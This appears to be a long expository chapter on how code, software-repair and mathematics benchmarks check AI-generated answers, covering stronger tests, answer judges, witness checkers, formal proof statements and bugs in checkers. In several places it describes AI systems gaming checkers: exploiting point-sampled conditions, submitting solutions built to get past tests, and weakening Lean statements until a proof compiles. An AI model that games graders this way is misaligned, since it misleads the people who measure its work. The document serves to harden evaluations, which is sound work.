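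A failed search is still worth something. Let q be the share of accepted programs that are wrong and h the chance that the search breaks a wrong one. Among the programs that survive, the share that are wrong is

q(1 − h) / (1 − qh).

If 100 of 1,000 accepted programs are wrong and the search finds counterexamples for half of the wrong ones, 950 programs remain and 50 of those are wrong, so the share of wrong programs falls from 10 to 5.3 percent. A second search by the same system would probably help less, since it would tend to miss the same bugs.

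Searching harder for counterexamples to some models' programs than to others' can also distort a leaderboard. Suppose two models each have 40 wrong programs among their accepted ones, and the designer searches for counterexamples only to the first model's programs. If the search succeeds for half of the wrong programs, the first model loses 20 accepted programs, while the second loses only those that happen to fail on the same inputs. Designers should search equally hard on every model's programs and run each new test on all submissions.

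### Writing tests without seeing the submissions

Attacking programs one at a time is also expensive. Xie and colleagues cite an estimate of $100,000 a year for attacking full-score submissions this way. In their own method, a coding agent sees only the problem statement and one correct solution, and writes up to 50 inputs per problem. The researchers then run these inputs on every submission, so no model or contestant is singled out.

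One agent exposed 589 wrong AtCoder submissions. They came from 74 of the 106 problems and formed 578 groups when the team sorted them by similarity of source code, so they were not near-copies of a few mistakes. New solvers without access to the audit's expected outputs later agreed with all of them, and a human review of 203 findings across the five agents overturned none. The finding that official tests miss these wrong programs therefore looks solid.

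The official tests remain slightly better at catching ordinary mistakes. The team ran both kinds of test on 26,682 submissions that AtCoder had originally rejected, leaving out programs whose only fault was being too slow. The official tests caught 93.6 percent, and the five agents' tests caught between 91.9 and 93.2 percent. Random tests with the same number of inputs as the agents' tests caught 10.9 percentage points fewer than the official ones. The official tests also rejected 1,136 submissions that one agent's tests missed, so a benchmark should add the new tests to the old ones rather than replace them.

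For new problems without public test suites, the agents' tests caught more wrong programs than the alternatives did. On 41 recent Codeforces problems, an agent's 50 inputs caught 95.2 percent of 63 wrong programs, while the method behind CodeContests+ caught 80.9 percent. The 63 included only programs that at least one of the compared methods had exposed, so these percentages are useful for comparing the methods but overstate how much each would catch. In a related comparison, an agent that could run code caught 90.3 percent of the wrong programs, while the same model answering once without running code caught 66.5 percent.

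The agents' advantage came from the later inputs. On another collection of wrong programs, a single random input did about twice as well as a single agent-written one, but additional random inputs soon found few new bugs. Towards the end, each agent-written input added nearly six times as much coverage as each random one.

### Plausible wrong patches

Software repairs are harder to test than contest programs because they rarely come with a precise definition of a legal input. Developers wrote most SWE-bench tests to confirm a particular fix. Yu and colleagues' system, SWE-ABS, strengthens these tests in two stages.

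In the first stage, a language model reads the issue, the human fix and the original tests, and writes more tests. The model then looks for tests that depend on details of the human fix and loosens them. A separate program traces which lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model writes tests for any of these lines that no test runs yet.

A test can run a line without checking its result, so the second stage looks for wrong behaviour that still passes. The model writes up to two altered versions of the human fix, meant to be plausible but wrong. In one example, a file format marks missing data with the word NO, which should be accepted in any mix of upper and lower case. The altered version accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". If a wrong version passes the tests, the model writes a test that rejects it. If a version behaves exactly like the human fix but fails a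 test, the model loosens that test.

In one example, the task was to change Django, a framework for building websites, so that it passes a password to a database program through an environment variable called PGPASSWORD. Environment variables must be text, so the human fix converts the password with `str(passwd)`. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five AI-written patches without the conversion passed that test but failed a new one with a password that wasn't text.

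The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8 percent) of the 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified and lowered the agents' scores by an average of 14.6 points. The first batch of generated tests accounted for 10.3 of those points, the tests for unrun lines for 1.0, and the plausible wrong patches for 3.3.

An earlier system, *UTBoost* (2025), also used language models to add tests to SWE-bench, but it didn't trace the affected lines or generate wrong patches. It reported insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. When Yu and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on the same 11,041 patches, the tests rejected 105 (1 percent), across ten tasks. The two task counts are compatible because the second includes a task only if a patch from one of the 30 agents fails the added tests.

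### Tests that insist on one particular fix

One set of additional tests rejected 1 percent of the patches, and another rejected 20 percent of the same patches. The second set may catch more mistakes, or it may reject more good patches. The risk of rejecting good patches is the main objection to using a reference solution to strengthen a suite. A human fix contains many choices that the task didn't require, and a test based on the fix can turn any of them into a requirement.

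Yu and colleagues found this problem in their own tests when they inspected all 500 tasks by hand. In 53 tasks, new tests depended on details of the human fix, and they revised or removed those tests before computing the 19.8 percent. They call 53/500 a false-negative rate of 10.6 percent, but, as Wu and colleagues point out, it measures the share of tasks with faulty new tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

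Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2 percent of the total, so these tasks don't explain most of the result. There is still some reason to doubt the repaired tests, which reject at least one patch in 45 of the 53 tasks (85 percent), compared with 206 of the other 447 (46 percent). The 53 tasks may be harder to get right, or some of their tests may still be too strict.

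The team also sorted 100 rejected patches by the mistake they contained. Logic errors made up 47 percent and incomplete fixes 35 percent. Every category was a kind of error, so the sorting doesn't estimate how many rejections were unfair. Yu and colleagues state in their public summary that one in five accepted solutions is incorrect, but it would be safer to say that one in five fails the stronger tests.

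Even the Django case is debatable. The issue, as the researchers summarise it, asks for a different way of passing the password and doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. A careful programmer might add the conversion anyway, but it would also be reasonable to assume that a password is always text.

Loosening a test doesn't always stop it from rejecting correct solutions. In a task from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, a generated test required one exact error message. The revised test requires the words "expected", "found" and "first column", and the names of two columns. A message such as "'time' must come before 'flux'" would still fail, even though it would be just as clear to a user.

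The original tests often reject correct solutions too. OpenAI's audits found many cases by hand, and Aggarwal and Hu (*Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, 2026) looked for them automatically. They gave two language models each task's description and tests and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 23 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35 percent of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. In one Django task, the fix should stop a date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year, but the test requires the exact result "0-0-0", which isn't specified in the issue.

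On tasks with known answers, the two judge models together flagged 89 percent of those with overly strict tests and 4 percent of those without. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the strict requirements and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61 percent passed. That is an upper estimate of how many were correct, because a loosened test can also accept wrong patches. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the failed patches passed.

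Results like these make it risky to treat a failed new test as proof that a patch is wrong. In a contest, people can usually use the validator and the problem statement to decide whether a test is fair, but for a software repair they have to compare the test with an informal description.

### Hidden cases but no hidden requirements

A benchmark has to keep some of its tests secret, so a test isn't unfair just because it is hidden. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats hidden cases as fair and hidden requirements as unfair. If a task asks for support for all valid JSON files, an unusual but valid JSON file is a fair hidden test. If the task asks for JSON and CSV, a test that also requires YAML, another file format, is unfair. The paper reports hidden requirements in CooperBench, a benchmark in which two agents build connected features of the same program.

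*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a procedure. An AI agent lists the requirements in the task description, examines an accepted solution and writes tests for requirements it may violate. The human fix must pass each test, which guards against wrong expected results, but it isn't used to decide what to test. A second agent then compares each test with the description alone and rejects the test if it demands anything the description doesn't support. These conditions resemble those for a contest hack, except that the test must check a requirement of the task, whereas a hack must use a legal input.

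One of their examples concerns assigning values to a list in reverse order. For a = [1, 2, 3], the instruction `a[::-1] = a` should produce [3, 2, 1]. An accepted solution overwrote the list while still reading from it, which would produce [1, 2, 1]. The official tests only assigned values from a separate list. Because the description covers reverse assignment in general, this is a hidden case. In another task, many solutions failed when a file name contained a colon, but the description didn't make clear how to handle one. The researchers attributed these failures to the description and did not count them against the solutions.

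The audit still rejected 34.4 percent of 4,487 accepted solutions from five benchmarks, including some written to get past the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, it rejected 7.6 percent, compared with 19.8 percent for SWE-ABS. Tests based on the description may be fairer, but the two studies also examined different models, so the difference doesn't measure how many of SWE-ABS's rejections were wrong.

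Even with this procedure, the result depends on how strictly the auditor reads the description. On Datacurve's benchmark DeepSWE, the audit rejected 1,240 of 2,848 solutions that the official tests had accepted. If all the solutions that those tests rejected were wrong, DeepSWE's false-accept rate would be about 27 percent. Datacurve reported 0.3 percent. Both studies used language models as judges, and the size of the difference suggests that they applied different standards.

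Yao and colleagues also tried a version that takes less work, reusing tests found on one solution for all other solutions to the same task. It rejected 1,822 of the accepted DeepSWE solutions, only about half of which the full audit had rejected. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions. Designers can limit such disputes by recording, next to each new test, the sentence in the task description that it enforces. If they can't find one, they should drop the test for existing submissions or state the requirement in a new version of the task.

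Excluding tests as unfair can change a ranking as much as adding tests does. Du and colleagues excluded 183 of CooperBench's 652 scoring units because the tests didn't match the task descriptions. Before the exclusions, their own system scored 63.0 percent and a rival scored 63.5 percent on the same units. Afterwards, their system led by 79.1 to 74.4 percent. They published their reasons and applied the same exclusions to every system, which is good practice. But people with no stake in the outcome should make such decisions, preferably before they see any scores.

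## Checking mathematical answers, constructions and formal proofs

Most mathematical benchmarks check a final answer, a constructed object or a formal proof, and have no test inputs to strengthen. Acceptance by the checker shows something different in each case.

One problem in the MATH benchmark asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|, given that |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The answer is 17. If a model submits "17", the checker can only confirm that the number matches the stored answer. If the model submits the polynomial 8x² − 8x + 1, the checker can confirm that it satisfies the constraint and that 8 + 8 + 1 = 17. This shows that the maximum is at least 17, but showing that it is no larger requires a proof.

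### Comparing final answers

A rule-based checker finds the final answer in a response, usually inside a box, and removes harmless differences in notation. It then reads the answer as a number or formula and tests whether it equals the reference. For formulas, it can subtract the reference from the answer and check whether the difference simplifies to zero. A good algebra program can confirm this way that (√6 + √2)/4 equals √(2 + √3)/2. The checker should apply the size limits described earlier before it evaluates anything.

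Comparing decimal values is simpler, but it can treat different numbers as equal. For example, e^(π√163) is within 10⁻¹² of the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744, so a checker that uses 64-bit floating-point numbers would accept the whole number as the exact value.

Rule-based checkers more commonly err by rejecting correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that such a checker can mark wrong. Some differ from the reference only by a space, as in `f(x) = 2 x` and `f(x)=2x`, or by a plus sign before the infinity symbol. Equivalent answers can also take very different forms, such as (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞) and "all real numbers except −4", an example from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

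Rule-based checkers also disagree with one another. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) includes a problem whose answer is a list of ten integers. A model gave the right ten but split them between two boxes of five. One checking script accepted the answer, while another script and a checking library rejected it. The accepting script and the rejecting library have almost the same name, so a benchmark should publish the exact software and version it used.

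Designers can avoid much of this by asking only for numbers or objects that an algebra program can represent. Luong and colleagues argue that this rules out many good problems, and they use a language model to compare answers instead.

### Rules or a model as the judge

A model-based judge can recognise equivalent answers that fixed rules miss. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compared two checkers on 50,000 answers from many subjects that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. The rule-based checker accepted 22.2 percent of them, and a model trained to check answers accepted 78.7 percent. The rule-based checker did worst on lists and free text, and it could fail even on multiple-choice questions when a model wrote out the option instead of giving its letter.

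The comparison covers only answers that Gemini accepted, so a checker that accepted everything would have scored 100 percent. Choosing between judges also requires knowing how they treat wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such measurements, includes the first two rows of this table, and the third comes from Luong and colleagues:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
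|---|---|---|
| A language model on MATH problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a specialised scoring model | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| A grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 1.5% |

These rates aren't a fair ranking of the judges because they come from different sets of answers. The wrong answers in the second row, for example, were artificially corrupted. But the rates show how much the choice of judge can matter. If they carried over to a new benchmark, a model that answers 20 percent of the problems correctly would score about 44 percent with the first judge and 14 percent with the second.

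The third row is the most trustworthy because the researchers compared the grader with human experts. The grader accepted one of 275 wrong answers and rejected eight of 525 correct ones. With only 275 wrong answers in the sample, the actual share of wrong answers it accepts could be as high as 2 percent. Other studies also rely on a model for their labels. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), GPT-4o decided which answers were correct, so the results measure agreement with GPT-4o.

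The same study keeps the task narrow by instructing the judge to compare the submitted answer with the reference and not to solve the problem. One version of the prompt leaves out the question to discourage overthinking. Omitting it is risky when the question determines what counts as an answer. For instance, 0.33 may be fine if the question asks for two decimal places but wrong if it asks for an exact fraction.

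A benchmark can sensibly run the rules first and send only the answers they reject to a model judge. This reduces false rejects with little extra compute. However, the combination accepts every wrong answer that either the rules or the judge would accept, so its false-accept rate is at least as high as the judge's. A person should therefore read a sample of the answers that only the judge accepted.

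### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even a perfect comparison of final answers doesn't show how a model reached its answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions whose final answers were correct. They counted a solution as flawed if it skipped essential steps, made a logical error, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept, but ignored slips that didn't affect the result.

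In one of their examples, the problem about |a| + |b| + |c|, a solution from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B assumed without giving a reason that the best polynomial equals 1 at x = 0, −1 at x = 1/2 and 1 at x = 1, which gave 8x² − 8x + 1. The solution checked that this polynomial obeys the rule and concluded that the maximum is 17, although it had shown only that 17 is possible.

The missing argument is short. If f(x) = ax² + bx + c, then

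- a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) − 4f(1/2)
- b = 4f(1/2) − 3f(0) − f(1)
- c = f(0)

Each value of f lies between −1 and 1, so |a| and |b| are at most 8 and |c| is at most 1. Their sum therefore can't exceed 17.

In two other examples, the model's result was wrong, but the problem asked only for a part of it that was right. One problem asks for the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The sum is about 3.85, and the model calculated 3.32, so it still answered 3 correctly. The other asks for the last digit of a tower of 24 powers of 24. The model used a tower of only four, but both towers are even powers of 24, which always end in 6.

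A fourth response, from Llama-3.1-70B, lists steps such as deriving and simplifying a formula. It carries out none of them, then gives the correct answer, 245.

The researchers checked answers from open 2024 models on three benchmarks. For the strongest mathematical model, the share of correct answers with flawed solutions rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. On the harder contest problems, this share was larger for general-purpose models than for models specialised in mathematics, mainly because the general-purpose models skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Scoring by pass@k, with up to 256 attempts, greatly raised the scores from automatic checking, but the gain was much smaller once people had read the solutions.

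None of these systems was a modern reasoning model, so the rates probably don't apply to current ones. The rates also depend on the standard used to judge the reasoning. A logical error shows a real gap in the reasoning, but a model that leaves a step out of its written answer may still have done that step correctly. All these responses deserve credit if the benchmark claims to measure only correct answers, and they count as false accepts only if the score is meant to measure sound reasoning.

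Automatic detection of flawed solutions was unreliable at the time. GPT-4o and two open models did poorly at picking out the flawed ones among 453 solutions that people had already checked. Scores for complete proofs are a better measure of reasoning, and they can be far lower than scores for answers. In Luong and colleagues' tests, Grok 4 correctly answered 73.1 percent of olympiad problems with short answers but earned 18.6 percent of the points on harder problems that required proofs. The problems differ, so the gap doesn't measure how often Grok 4 guessed.

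### Making answers harder to guess

Guessing raises a score less when each question has more plausible answers. A model that can solve 40 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest will score about 70 percent. If each answer could equally well be any whole number from 0 to 999, guessing would add less than 0.1 percentage points. Guessing can add more than this in practice, because small numbers and round numbers are common answers.

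Models can also guess from a pattern in small cases. Suppose the task is to count the regions of a disc when straight lines join every pair of n points on its edge and no three lines cross at one point inside it. For one to five points, the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which suggests 2ⁿ⁻¹, but the answer for six points is 31. A benchmark that uses five points would accept an answer based on the false pattern. Using twelve points would catch the error, because the pattern gives 2,048 and the right answer is 562.

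Luong and colleagues altered 400 olympiad problems to make memorised or guessed answers less useful. In one, they replaced the general n with a particular number to make the pattern harder to guess, and added irrelevant details. In another, they changed the question from finding all possible values of k to finding all even numbers d for which an equation has an even number of solutions. Every model they tested scored lower on the altered problems. Some of the new versions are harder, which may explain part of the drop, so it doesn't show how much guessing had helped.

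Asking for several related quantities also helps, as in the mechanics problems described earlier. A problem can also ask for an object that attains the best value, so that a checker can examine the object directly.

### Checking a constructed object

*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements. Half the problems require both a written proof and a witness, such as a colouring or a graph, in a fixed format. A separate program checks each witness.

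One example is a problem from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. A mountain has n² stations at different heights, and two companies, A and B, each run k cable cars. Each car goes from one station to a higher one. Within a company, no two cars share a starting point or a finishing point, and a car that starts higher also finishes higher. A company links two stations if a passenger can travel up from one to the other using only its cars. The task is to find the smallest k that guarantees two stations linked by both companies.

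The answer is n² − n + 1. For n = 3, there are nine stations and the answer is 7. A valid witness with six cars per company shows that six are not enough:

| Company | Cars |
|---|---|
| A | 1→2, 2→3, 4→5, 5→6, 7→8, 8→9 |
| B | 1→4, 2→5, 3→6, 4→7, 5→8, 6→9 |

Company A links stations only within the groups 1–2–3, 4–5–6 and 7–8–9, while Company B links them only within 1–4–7, 2–5–8 and 3–6–9. No two stations are linked by both companies.

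*ComBench* uses the case n = 33, with 1,089 stations and 1,056 cars per company. Its checker first confirms that the construction consists of two sets of pairs of whole numbers. It then checks the number of cars, the range of the station numbers, the upward direction of each car, the distinct starting and finishing points, and the order of the cars. Finally, it follows each company's cars to find every pair of stations they link, and rejects the construction if both companies link the same pair.

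Only the last test checks the main requirement. In the small example, suppose B instead runs 1→3, 2→4, 3→5, 4→6, 5→7 and 6→8. These cars pass all the structural tests, and A and B share no car. But A links stations 1 and 3 through station 2, and B links them directly. A checker that compared only individual cars would accept this wrong witness.

Zhang and colleagues run each checker on a reference witness before admitting a problem. This catches checkers that reject the reference, but a checker that tests nothing would also pass, so they use a language model and human reviewers to look for missing constraints. Designers can also test that the checker rejects wrong witnesses like the one above, with at least one for each condition.

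### Why a valid witness is not a proof

The six-car arrangement shows that the answer is at least 7. Proving that seven cars always create a pair linked by both companies takes a separate argument. Under the rules, each company's cars form separate chains of stations. With no cars there are nine chains of one station each, and every car joins two chains, so a company with seven cars has two chains. One of A's two chains has at least five stations. Since B also has only two chains, at least two of those five stations are on the same B chain, so both companies link them.

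A witness for one size doesn't prove the general formula. A good proof doesn't guarantee a valid witness either, because the written argument may include a claim that an object exists without a full description of it. *ComBench* lowers a high proof score when the witness fails, but leaves a low score unchanged.

The two scores often diverge:

| Model | Proof score | Valid witnesses |
|---|---|---|
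| GPT-5.5 | 72.3% | 75.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 24.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 20.9% | 15.0% |

The proof score is the share of available points that a language model awarded, so the two columns measure different things. Some witnesses also fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics. A correct construction in the wrong format counts as invalid, which is a false reject unless the required format was clear and reasonable.

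### Conditions that hold only at the sampled points

A checker can examine all the cars in a finite list, but it can't evaluate a condition at every point from 0 to 1. A tempting shortcut is to test a grid of points. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere on that interval, and a model submits

g(x) = 1/2 − sin²(10πx).

At x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the sine is zero and g(x) is 1/2, so all eleven tests pass. But at x = 0.05, the sine is 1 and g(x) is −1/2. The function is negative on half of the interval.

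A finer grid would expose this function but miss one that oscillates faster. Random points work better against regular oscillation. Each has a 50 percent chance of exposing g, so 20 independent points would all miss it about one time in a million. But they would almost certainly miss a function that is negative only on an interval a billionth wide.

Narrow violations are more likely when a program searches for the highest score, because breaking the rule between tested points can raise the score. In the problem about |a| + |b| + |c|, suppose the checker tests the rule only at x = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The polynomial (25/3)x² − (25/3)x + 1 passes at all six points, with a total of about 17.67, which is above the true maximum of 17. But it breaks the rule at x = 0.5, where its value is −13/12, below the limit of −1.

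In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve search programs, to 67 mathematical problems. When a checker replaced a global condition such as positivity with tests at separate points, the search sometimes exploited the approximation instead of finding a valid solution.

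There are better ways to check such conditions. A quadratic reaches its extremes on an interval either at the ends or at its turning point, so three evaluations are enough. For other functions, a limit on the slope restricts how far the function can drop between grid points. If the slope never exceeds L in size, the grid points are h apart and the smallest sampled value is s, then the function is at least s − Lh/2 everywhere.

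For example, the slope of 1.1 − sin²(10πx) is at most 10π, or about 31.4. Sampling the function at 201 points 0.005 apart gives a smallest value of 0.1. Every point between samples is within 0.0025 of one, so the function is at least 0.1 − 31.4 × 0.0025, or about 0.02. The samples and the slope limit together therefore prove that it is positive.

Testing a formula on a few whole numbers leaves a similar gap. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The construction uses at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 5, that is at most 53 of the 125 points in the grid.

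When another AI system derived a formula for the size of such a set, the researchers compared it with the actual sizes for several primes. Agreement gave them some confidence in the formula, but no finite number of matches would prove it for all primes. In one case, they also had a third system produce a formal proof. In four dimensions, they had no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, and the argument was too hard for the third system, so they checked the proof by hand.

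### Exact arithmetic and rounding in a safe direction

Rounding errors can also make a failed condition look satisfied. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) studies the exponent ω, which describes how the work of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers grows with n. The usual school method takes about n³ steps. The paper lowered the best known upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. This improvement of only 0.000162 left little room for rounding errors.

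An earlier theorem turns the question into a search for numbers that satisfy certain constraints. Any valid solution proves an upper bound on ω, but doesn't show that the bound is the best possible. The new solution has nearly seven million adjustable numbers. The search used ordinary decimals, so a tiny error could have made an invalid solution look valid.

For the final check, the researchers rounded the numbers to exact fractions and did the remaining arithmetic exactly. Most logarithms are not fractions, so the researchers replaced each one with a fraction that was slightly too large or slightly too small, whichever made the constraint harder to satisfy.

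The main constraint requires its left-hand side to be at least 8 × log₂ 7, which is about 22.459. Whole-number arithmetic shows that log₂ 7 lies between 14/5 and 17/6, because 7⁵ is greater than 2¹⁴ and 7⁶ is less than 2¹⁷.

A checker that used the lower bound would require only 22.4, so it would accept a left-hand side of 22.43, which is too small. The upper bound is safe because the checker would then require about 22.67, and every solution it accepted would satisfy the real constraint. It would reject a valid solution with a left-hand side of 22.5, but tighter fractions would let it accept that one.

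### What a proof kernel checks

A formal proof states the whole argument in a language that a computer can check. In Lean, a widely used system for such proofs, a small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, earlier results or axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Unless the software has a bug, a proof that the kernel accepts establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, for every case the statement covers.

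The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined five Lean benchmarks in 13 versions, with about 10,000 problems in total. Their automatic tools produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases the tools proved that something was wrong, such as a false theorem or contradictory assumptions. Half of those cases were statements that one benchmark had declared as axioms. Some problems appear in several versions, so the counts don't give an error rate.

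Many of the errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0, and so does dividing by zero. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) explains why such "junk values" are harmless inside a proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, uses only addition, powers and inequality, so a Lean proof could use division in any step without changing what the theorem means. A junk value in the statement itself, however, can change the theorem's meaning.

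### How a wrong statement lets a trivial proof through

One problem in the FormalMath benchmark concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which, for every positive whole number n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n always divides aₙ. The sequence begins 2, 2, 6, 12, so, for example, 3 divides the third term and 4 divides the fourth.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the Lean version mistakenly allows n = 0. In Lean's main library, the set of divisors of 0 is empty, so the sum is 0. But 2⁰ is 1, so the assumption requires 0 to equal 1. A contradiction implies every statement, so a proof can reach the desired conclusion in a few lines without using any property of the sequence, and the kernel correctly accepts it.

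An earlier version of another benchmark, CombiBench, contained a similar mistake in a problem about a word that repeats after N letters and after no smaller number. The formal statement allowed the smaller number to be 0. Every word "repeats" after zero letters, so no word could satisfy the assumptions. The maintainers have since corrected the statement.

Statements can also be too weak without being contradictory. One version of an easy problem defines the operation a * b = aᵇ + bᵃ and requires a proof that 2 * 6 = 100. Another drops the operation and requires only a proof that 2⁶ + 6² = 100. Some versions of one olympiad problem require a proof of the main inequality but omit the question of when the two sides are equal.

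Formal statements of research problems can also be weaker than intended. An AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of the formal version of problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had noticed until then that this version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended.

Other errors make a true claim impossible to prove. One FormalMath problem compares the set of numbers a² + 1 with the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The second set should contain the first. But for b = 1, 2 and 3, Lean replaces the negative value of b² − 4b with 0, so the formula gives 5 each time instead of 2, 1 and 2. As a result, 2 is in the first set but not the second, so no correct proof exists.

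Unprovable statements lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 of them and tested two models on both versions. Neither model solved any of the original statements, but one solved three of the corrected ones and the other solved two. In a different benchmark, repairing weak statements lowered scores.

Before release, designers can run automatic searches for a contradiction among the assumptions and for a counterexample to the conclusion. They should also test 0, 1 and the empty set by hand. Language models can compare a statement with the original problem, but they raise many false alarms. On a set of 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the labelled errors, but only 24 percent of its warnings were correct. It is therefore useful for choosing which statements a person should read, but it should not make the final decision.

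### Comparing the statement and the axioms

Even when the benchmark's statement of a theorem is correct, a submission may prove a different theorem. A model that edits a file until it compiles may drop a condition or change a definition. The grader must therefore compare both the theorem and every definition it uses with the reference. Two theorems with identical text can have different meanings if their files define "prime" differently.

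Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, apply these checks to 200 research problems, of which 110 were resolved in 2026 and 90 are still open. Their first checker compiles the reference statement and the submission separately, compares the statements and definitions, and runs the submitted proof through the kernel again. It permits only the three standard axioms of Lean's mathematical library:

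- Propositional extensionality treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- The axiom of choice provides an element of any collection known to be non-empty.
- Quotient soundness treats equivalent objects as equal after they have been grouped together.

With any other axiom, the model could assume what it was supposed to prove. Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof also lets the model assume the missing part, so the checker rejects files that contain the placeholder.

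A second, independently written checker repeats the comparison and the kernel check, and a problem counts as solved only if both checkers accept the proof. This makes a false accept less likely when the two programs have different bugs, but both would accept a valid proof of a badly translated statement. Before using the first checker, the team ran a self-test with examples it must accept and others it must reject. The second checker passed 16 standard tests of its own. Finding bugs in programs that call a proof kernel takes more tests than these.

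For yes-or-no questions, a submission must state "true" or "false" and prove that the answer is right. The checker allows no other expression, because a model could otherwise give the question itself as the answer and prove only that the question is equivalent to itself. The benchmark also gives no credit for an answer without a proof, since a guess would be right about half the time.

Yao and colleagues screened the statements by having two AI reviewers examine each one and by running several standard proof tools, which neither proved nor disproved any of the 200. If a submission proves an open problem, or the opposite of a known answer, the team reviews the statement before claiming a result, since a mistake in the statement may be the simpler explanation. Real solutions are also possible, as AI systems supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 resolved problems.

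An accepted proof also doesn't show where the idea came from. Seven models with live web access produced 181 accepted proofs over two rounds of testing, but in 167 cases the model had first retrieved a published solution. Without that access, no model solved more than 7 of 40 resolved problems in a single round.

### Specifications that allow wrong outputs

Formal proofs can also establish that a program meets its specification, a precise description of the permitted inputs and outputs. This avoids the limits of a test suite, but only if the specification rules out every wrong output. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) built *VeriContest*, a benchmark of 1,006 contest problems with specifications, programs and proofs, and used known-wrong outputs to look for gaps in the specifications.

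In one problem, a program must return the first and last positions of a target value in a sorted list, or [−1, −1] if the target isn't there. For [5, 7, 7, 8] and the target 7, the right output is [1, 2]. An early specification didn't require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so a program could have returned an output such as [−9, −8] and still had a valid proof that it met the specification. Adding the missing condition fixed the error.

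The team produced wrong outputs by having a language model write plausible but faulty programs, using an automatic tool to make small changes to the correct program, and altering correct outputs directly. The median problem has 2,610 of these negative tests. The team could turn 85 percent of the output rules into ordinary programs, and running them on the tests exposed 60 incomplete specifications that human experts had already reviewed for completeness.

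The team reviewed the remaining 15 percent by hand because some rules refer to infinitely many values, and no program can test them all. A specification that passes may still allow a wrong output that nobody generated. As with other negative test suites, correct outputs need testing too, so *VeriContest* proves, for each specification, that a program accepted by the original contest site meets it.

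## Testing the checker itself

A benchmark can record the wrong verdict even if its proof checker has no bugs, because another program has to read the checker's result. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) describes such a mistake in a system for answering questions about programs, as it stood in July 2026. One question was whether any whole number squared in 64-bit arithmetic gives 3. None does, because every square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, and 3 leaves a remainder of 3. The system turned the question into a logical formula that can be satisfied only if such a number exists. A solver wrote a proof that nothing satisfies the formula, and a separate program, drat-trim, checked the proof.

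The last line that matters in drat-trim's output is "s VERIFIED" for a good proof and "s NOT VERIFIED" for a bad one. The code that read this output searched it for the word VERIFIED, so it recorded success in both cases. The repair is to compare the whole line:

```
# Accepts "s NOT VERIFIED"
ok = "VERIFIED" in output

# Accepts only the exact line
ok = "s VERIFIED" in output.splitlines()
```

A test exposed the bug by supplying a deliberately false proof, which the system accepted. Ordinary use would never have exposed it. The solver's proofs were valid, so "success" was the right verdict, and on machines without drat-trim the code stopped with an error before it reached the search.

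A second proof checker in the same system, cake_lpr, has been mathematically proven correct. But it finishes with exit code 0, the usual sign of success, even when it rejects a proof, so code that looked only at the exit code would have accepted every proof.

Mistakes in checkers are common. *VerifierBench* audited the checkers of 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and excluded 45 because of defects in the source material. In 35 of the 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, the code that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. Another task's test looked for a pop-up alert in a web page, and if the browser failed to start, the test took that as proof that no alert had appeared. In three SWE-bench tasks, an empty test report could earn full credit.

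### Why a damaged proof can still be valid

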